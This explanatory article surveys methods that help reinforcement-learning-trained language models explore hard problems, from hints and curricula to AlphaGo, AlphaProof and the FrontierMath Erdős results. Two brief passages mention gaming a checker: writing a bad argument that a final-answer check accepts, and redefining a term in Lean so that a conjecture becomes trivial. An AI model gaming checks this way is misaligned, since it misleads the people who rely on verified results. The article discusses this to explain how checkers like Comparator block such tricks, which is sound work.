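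The tests covered four kinds of science question and the use of software tools. After ten hours of training with this method, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 75.0% across the five tests, compared with 72.1% for ordinary RL. Distillation from a copy of the model reached 70.2% when the copy saw an expert's solutions and 73.3% when it saw the model's own correct solutions. These are the best scores at any point in training, which favours every method. The model could already answer 30% to 60% of the questions before training, so the comparison is better evidence about speed and final accuracy than about problems the model never solves.

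Unlike working forwards, revealing the answer also creates a risk that the model will write a bad argument to reach it, and a check on the final answer will accept that argument.

### Solved examples that disappear from the prompt

A hint can also come from other problems. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples in front of some training problems. The probability of including them falls linearly from 50% to zero over a run of 500 steps. The model always has to attempt some problems unaided, so it can't come to depend on the examples.

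The researchers prepared 20 examples for each of five kinds of puzzle, with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. They trained two models with three billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. Adding the examples to GRPO improved the results for both models on all five kinds of puzzle, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on sorting words alphabetically, where the Qwen model rose from 53.3% to 75.7%.

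The results were less consistent with another RL algorithm. The examples raised the Qwen model's score on word sorting from 20% to 67%, but lowered its score on a puzzle about rearranging matrices from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples have to suit the task.

Their best evidence on hard exploration comes from Q, a programming language used in finance that has little public code. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had been trained on some Q but solved none of the test problems.

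| Training | Valid Q code | Average share of tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| None, with examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| RL | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| RL with disappearing examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Ordinary RL could make progress here because a program earned part of the reward for each test it passed, but the model mostly learned to write valid code. The examples hardly helped before training, yet adding them to RL raised the share of problems solved fivefold. A small early advantage can have a large effect because each success makes the next one more likely. The final scores come from prompts that contained no examples, so the model had learned something it could use without them.

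### Finding the edge of what a model can do

Both kinds of hint take work to prepare, and they are wasted on problems the model would learn without them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, first measure where the model needs help. They draw up to 256 answers to each problem, three times over, and record how many attempts the model needs to get its first correct answer. "Frontier" problems need between 33 and 256 attempts on average, and "beyond" problems need more.

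They then pick the ten frontier problems closest to the lower limit of that band and the ten beyond problems that the model comes closest to solving. A stronger model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the researchers train the model on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, they run GRPO on a range of problems, with enough solvable ones that most groups contain a success. The solutions only have to make a hard problem easy enough for the model to solve occasionally during RL. The researchers repeat the process twice, measuring the model again each time.

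Cai and colleagues tested five starting models with seven or eight billion parameters on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 and on MATH-500. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by half a point, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings. The curriculum raised it by 9.8 points and also raised first-attempt accuracy for every model.

The model can solve more problems within 256 attempts, but RL may not be the cause. The curriculum includes some distillation, which raised pass@k in Yue and colleagues' experiments. It uses only 60 distilled solutions, though a thousand were enough to change how s1 worked through problems. Training on the same 60 solutions without RL would show how much they contribute. Lucky guesses may also explain part of the gain, as in the pass@k dispute.

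### Giving rare successes more weight

All these methods add information, but a model can also learn more from the few successes that do occur. Ordinary RL maximises the success rate p, averaged over problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of p instead, as SFT does with the probability of a demonstration. Like SFT on a model's own correct answers, this weights each problem by 1/p, so raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 100%.

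They connect this to pass@k through the series

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The gradient of log p is the sum of the gradients of pass@k over every k, each weighted by 1/k, so maximising log p improves pass@k at every k. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. N samples per problem are enough for an unbiased estimate of the first N terms, so extra samples bring training closer to the full objective.

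The new method, MaxRL, changes one line of GRPO's code. Both methods subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, but GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while MaxRL divides it by the mean. The table shows the resulting advantage of each correct answer in a group of 16.

| Correct answers out of 16 | No division | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
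| 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

A single success gets almost four times as much weight as under GRPO, and nearly solved problems lose the extra weight GRPO gives them. The first row stays empty because there is still no correct answer to reinforce.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model guessed each photograph's category and received a reward only when it was correct. Plain RL made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per photograph, while MaxRL with enough guesses learned almost as well as ordinary supervised training. Random guessing would produce the right category at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time, so plain RL did find successes but gave them too little weight. On reasoning tasks, the researchers report that models trained with MaxRL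 used samples up to 20 times as efficiently as those trained with GRPO, provided a perfect checker picked out the correct answer.

### Bonuses for unusual answers

A bonus for unusual behaviour can provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. In games, the bonus often depends on how rarely the agent has visited a position. Salimans and Chen list two such methods that scored about 3,700 and 6,600 in Montezuma's Revenge. Stanley and Clune (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, put the best algorithm's average score at 11,347, apparently excluding agents that learned from a demonstration. They announced that their own method had solved the game. A recorded demonstration may therefore save much searching without being strictly necessary.

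For a language model, a simple bonus could be c/√n, where n is the number of times an answer appears in its group. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong: six are 12, one is 15 and one is 40. With c = 0.1, each 12 gets a bonus of 0.04 and the other two answers get 0.10 each. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those two answers each have an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both had been correct. Making c smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the division cancels it.

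A small novelty bonus can dominate training on the hardest problems, where it rewards a new mistake as much as a solution. Novelty is a more useful signal in a game, where reaching a new room is often progress, than in mathematics, where there are endless ways to be wrong. Exploratory preference optimisation has an advantage because a person or another source of preferences judges the unusual replies.

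Rewarding randomness also takes careful tuning. Salimans and Chen gave their agent a bonus for varied actions. The agent made too many mistakes to finish the game when its actions varied too much, and it stopped learning when they varied too little.

### How SFT affects the exploration that follows

The most common way to raise a model's success rate above zero is to run SFT before RL. SFT also lowers the probability of everything the demonstrations leave out, which may include better solutions. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, models fine-tuned on a single strategy did not discover the other strategy during RL.

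In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefit of SFT while doing less damage. At each position, ordinary SFT trains the model to give the demonstrated token a probability of 100%. GIFT sets its target by multiplying the token's probability under the base model by e^b and rescaling, so the alternatives keep their probabilities relative to each other. With b = 10, a token whose base probability is 1% gets a target of about 99.5%.

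SFT used 10,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and RL used another 10,000. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of mathematics and programming.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 53.9% | 26.3% |
| SFT only | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| SFT, then RL | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| GIFT, then RL | 59.6% | 39.1% |

Both models did better with SFT than with RL alone, and the weaker Llama model gained almost eight points. But RL added almost nothing after ordinary SFT. This is consistent with SFT having left too few alternatives to choose from, although the RL run was only one pass through the problems and may have been too short to add much.

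Measurements taken before RL support the same explanation for Qwen. On four mathematics tests, ordinary SFT gave slightly better first-attempt accuracy than GIFT (46.6% against 46.1%), but GIFT did better with eight attempts (63.2% against 58.0%). A developer who looked only at first attempts would have started RL from the SFT model, which did worse after RL. On Llama, the two scored almost the same at every number of attempts before RL, yet GIFT still did better afterward, so variety measured this way can't be the whole explanation.

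The size of the effect is also a little puzzling. For Qwen, Zhao and colleagues set b to 20, which multiplies the odds of the demonstrated token by almost 500 million. The target then differs noticeably from ordinary SFT only for tokens to which the base model gave extremely low probability. Perhaps most of the damage from ordinary SFT comes from pushing those tokens toward 100% probability. Some of the lead may also come from tuning, since the researchers chose b after a small trial that measured accuracy on mathematics tests after RL.

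### What each method needs from outside

The methods differ most in how much somebody else must already know about the problem.

| Method | Outside information | Helps when every attempt fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from a recording | One complete success, and a way to restart from any point in it | Yes |
| AlphaStar's use of replays | 971,000 human games | Yes |
| Part of a reference solution | A solution to each hard problem | Yes |
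| Curriculum with a teacher | Solutions to 20 selected problems per round | Yes, near the edge of the model's ability |
| Disappearing examples | 20 to 50 solved examples of similar problems | Yes, if the examples suit the task |
| Final answer as a hint | Only the answer that the check already uses | Yes, if the model can reason towards it |
| Bonus for unusual answers | None | Yes, but without direction |
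| More weight on rare successes | None | No |

A hint is a kind of demonstration, even if the model never trains to copy it. A model that solves a problem after seeing half of its solution has done more than it could alone, but no more than the person who wrote the solution. Li and Liu's objection to unequal comparisons therefore applies if such a model is compared with one that learned by RL from answers alone.

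A hint can still lead to something its author did not know. Salimans and Chen's agent outscored the recording it learned from because the game kept scoring it after it had matched the recording. When a check only marks a mathematics answer right or wrong, a correct answer can't score higher than the reference, so the model can exceed the reference only on other problems, including ones that nobody has solved. Unsolved problems have no known solution to start from and no answer to reveal, so any help has to come from related problems or from the search itself.

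## Go and mathematics: results no human had demonstrated

The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players without studying any human games. It searched ahead from each position and trained on what the search found. Researchers have since applied the same idea to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof as strictly as it can score a game.

### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

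In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation.

The first version of AlphaGo began by imitating human players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server. After three weeks of training, the network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

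The researchers then improved a copy of this network with reinforcement learning (RL). Over one day, the copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. The researchers then had the improved copy play 30 million more games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the game's winner from that position.

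### How search finds a better move than the network proposes

AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations from the current position before choosing a move, rather than playing the move its network rates highest. Each simulation has four steps.

1. The program follows moves down a tree of positions it has already examined. At each position it picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the move's average result so far and u is a bonus.
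2. When it reaches a new position, the imitation network gives every legal move a probability P.
3. The program estimates who will win by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a fast, rough game played to the end.
4. It adds this estimate to the average Q of every move on the path.

The bonus is

u = c·P·√(ΣN)/(1 + N),

where N counts the simulations that have tried the move, ΣN is the total for all moves in the position, and c sets how much the program explores. A move that the network considers likely gets tried early, but its bonus shrinks with each visit. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most.

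Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but A wins 45% of the time and B wins 60%. With c = 1 and accurate estimates, the visits divide as follows.

| Simulations | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 42% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% |

The search corrects the network because it looks at where each move leads, while the network judges the position at a glance.

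Silver and colleagues measured what each part of the program was worth.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network without search | 1,517 |
| Imitation network and search, with fast games only | 2,416 |
| The same, with the value network added | 2,890 |
| The same, on many machines | 3,140 |

These ratings allow a rough comparison with the demonstrators. Crazy Stone, a program ranked 6 dan on the same server, scored 1,929, and Silver and colleagues equate one dan with about 230 points, which puts 9 dan near 2,620. The imitation network alone was therefore probably weaker than the weakest players it had learned from. With search it reached about 8 dan, although everything it had learned still came from human games. It passed the strongest demonstrators only with the value network, which had learned from self-play. In October 2015 the version on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European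 champion, by five games to none. (He won two of five faster, informal games.)

The RL-improved network was a stronger player than the imitation network but worse at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while RL settles on one. Language models similarly lose variety when RL raises their first-attempt accuracy.

### AlphaGo Zero: training the network towards the search

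AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. It started from random play and, as Silver and Hassabis describe in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), repeated a loop in which the network guides the search and the search improves the network. During each game, the program records the share of visits π(a) that the search gave every move a, and afterwards it records the winner, z. Training then minimises

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a),

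where v is the network's prediction of the winner and p(a) its probability for each move. (The full loss also has a small penalty on large weights.)

The second term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, with the search replacing the human demonstrator. In the example above, 1,000 simulations reduce the figure for A from 80% to 16%, and training moves the network towards 16%. The next search then starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that always plays a little better than the network alone.

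After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by 100 games to none. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (*Nature*, 2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's final rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The network without search was nearly as strong as the program that had used search to beat Fan Hui.

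Silver and Hassabis credit the improvement to freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 result can't establish that, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and training method. In a fairer test, reported in the *Nature* paper, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training. Accuracy at predicting human moves is evidently a poor measure of strength for a player that has surpassed humans.

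This test compares self-play with imitation alone, so it doesn't show whether starting self-play from human games is harmful. AlphaGo Master began with human games, then trained with much the same RL method as AlphaGo Zero, and also surpassed the best humans. Its rating of 4,858 was a little over 300 points below AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero's larger final network and 40 days of training could also have contributed to the gap. The two programs show that demonstrations are unnecessary in Go, and that starting from them doesn't limit a program to the demonstrators' level.

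### What Go provides and mathematics lacks

Three features of Go make this possible. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out the result of any sequence of moves without playing it against a person. The outcome is certain, because the rules decide who has won, and no policy can exploit an error in that judgement as it can with a learned reward model. Practice is also unlimited. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and one side wins every game, so even two random players produce successes to learn from. (A winner in every game isn't sufficient, since AlphaStar's RL did very badly without human replays. StarCraft players can't see most of what their opponent is doing, which makes it much harder to search ahead.)

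Mathematics can have the first two features if the proofs are written in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. A user builds the proof with commands called tactics, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. For example, a user proving that some prime is larger than n can use one tactic to define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Two goals then remain, that p is prime and that p is larger than n.

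Mathematics lacks the third feature, an opponent that automatically supplies problems of the right difficulty. People have also written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof deals with the shortage. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some translations are wrong, but they are still precise statements that the program can practice on, and disproving a false one counts as a success.

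AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. It first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The final stage, RL, took about 80,000 processor-days. As in Go, the network proposes moves (here, tactics) and estimates how promising a position is, and a tree search uses both.

The program loses one point for each tactic, so it favors short proofs. When a proof splits into several goals, all of them must be proved, and the program scores the position by the longest branch. If one goal takes two more tactics and the other five, the position scores −5 rather than −7.

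The solve rate on problems outside the training data rose throughout RL, and the search became more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier copies couldn't reach this level with vastly more search. At least within the budgets they tried, extra search didn't let the earlier copies catch up, whereas in the pass@k dispute extra attempts let a base model catch up with its trained version.

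For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it has seen the problem, which is called test-time RL. A generator writes many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof trains on these with the same RL method, which adapts the network to the kind of reasoning the target needs. The variants serve the same purpose as the moving starting point in Montezuma's Revenge, but they don't require a known solution.

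Hubert and colleagues report the gains from search and from test-time RL separately. Raising the search budget from two processor-minutes per problem to 12 processor-hours, a 360-fold increase, raised scores by over 10 percentage points on olympiad problems and on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Test-time RL added another 15 points but used up to hundreds of processor-days per problem. If search had kept improving at the same rate, another 360-fold increase, to 180 processor-days, would have added about ten points. A large part of the 15 points might therefore come from the extra computation rather than learning.

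At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry program, it earned a silver medallist's score, though it took days of computation and contestants have only hours. AlphaProof went well beyond the proof steps it had imitated, but the best contestants still scored higher, and the organisers already had a solution to every problem.

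### Searching or training on a single open problem

In some open problems, the goal is to find an object that a program can score. For example, split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and subtract each member of the second group from each member of the first. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give no difference more than once. Erdős asked how small the count of the most frequent difference can be. For large n, this minimum is about c·n for some constant c, and mathematicians know that c is at least 0.379. Any construction gives an upper limit on c, which a computer can calculate exactly.

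AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for such constructions without changing the weights of a language model. Gemini models propose changes to a program that builds the object, an evaluator runs the program and scores the result, and a database keeps the better programs and puts them into later prompts. All the learning within a run takes place in the database and the prompts, and in DeepMind's tests the results were worse without this evolutionary process. AlphaEvolve lowered the limit on c from 0.380927 to 0.380924. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method since 1969. DeepMind reports that, on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in a fifth.

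*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) instead trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on that single problem. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, often starting from its best earlier solutions, and RL then updates its weights. This lowered the limit to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's but still tiny.

Ordinary RL would be a poor choice here because it maximises the average score, and a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise

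(1/β)·log E[exp(β·r)],

which gives high scores much more weight. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.9 once in ten attempts and 0.4 otherwise. The second has the lower average, 0.45. With β = 10, however, its value under this objective is 0.68 and the first policy's is 0.5, so training favours the gambler.

The two systems used different language models, so their results alone don't show that training works better than search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew the same total of 25,600 attempts from their model without training it, and report that training did better. This is better evidence that RL contributed something.

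In both systems the score can keep rising past the best human result. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems require proving a general statement, with no object to score. For those problems, the reward has to come from a proof checker, and a failed proof gets no reward.

### Open problems from Erdős's list

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. The list became an informal test of AI. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found solutions that were already in the literature and missing from Bloom's site.

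Later results were stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Adamczewski and Bloom count the conjecture among three famous problems whose solution by AI was "a watershed moment". That August OpenAI published results by a model named Astra on ten more open problems, with Lean proofs, though none had been peer reviewed at the time.

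Announcements like these report successes but not how many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that also counts failures. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. To succeed, it must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

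A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
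| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts, on most of the remaining problems, all failed. The attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Each success cost less than $1,400, so a developer who published only the table would give a very misleading idea of the cost.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that was not yet public, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. The release settled several of Bloom's problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions from any source. Because Bloom had fixed his list in August, OpenAI couldn't have chosen it to suit the model. But the 12 problems solved since the first report don't count towards any model's score unless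 the model solved them in an official run, and OpenAI has not published how many attempts its solutions took.

### What a Lean proof settles

For its own runs, Epoch AI accepts a proof only after a program called Comparator confirms that it proves exactly the given statement from the permitted axioms. This blocks tricks such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. As a reward, the check is much stricter than a learned judge, and it takes much less work than human refereeing. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which thirty experts had to review 39 proofs written in ordinary language.

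A person still has to check that the Lean statement means what the problem asks. One earlier program resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom, those statements cover only seven problems, of which the program unambiguously resolved four. One of the other three concerned the "density" of a set of numbers. The program proved the claim under one definition of density and disproved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

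Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a model look weaker than it is. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finished translating it into Lean.

### What deserves the credit

Nobody had demonstrated a full solution to any of the open problems on these lists, so solving one exceeds the best human in a narrow but real sense. It is much harder to say which part of the system was responsible. The answer is clear for AlphaGo Zero, which had only self-play and search. AlphaProof's developers could at least compare saved copies of one network. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained Astra or the model behind the October manuscripts.

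Computation accounts for some of the successes. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the $300 limit, so Astra would not have found those proofs within the standard budget. But a larger budget isn't enough on its own, since the other 172 attempts failed. The tools around the model seem to matter less. Epoch AI let the models delegate work to copies of themselves and search 476,000 mathematics papers, but neither ability improved accuracy in tests on another set of conjectures.

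Astra also differs from the models that scored zero. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, and another model with a similar success rate would very probably have solved them in its single attempt. The scores alone, 2 against 0 on 68 problems, could easily differ by luck. Astra's advantage could come from the RL, a larger or better pre-trained network, or new data.

Some of the gap may also come from who chose the problems. A commenter quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, working in their ordinary chat interfaces, later proved one of Astra's ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, which are algebraic structures that finite permutations cannot approximate. Knowing that a problem is within reach helps, so this doesn't show that the older models match Astra, but it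 suggests that part of the ability was there before anyone gave a model the right problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra failed on other major problems, but has not said how many there were or how much guidance people gave.

Pre-training might have supplied most of the ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change to a known method can solve even a famous problem. A model that has read most of the mathematical literature is well placed to find such combinations, just as the model trained on fictional facts could answer questions that no single expert could. RL might then have trained the model to pursue an argument for 15 hours and discard failed attempts. Specialists will need some time to decide how much of the October material contains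 new ideas.

A direct test would repeat the pass@k comparison on open problems, giving the base model and the finished model the same search program and budget. It would be expensive, because the base model may succeed so rarely that measuring its success rate would take many attempts, each costing hundreds of dollars.
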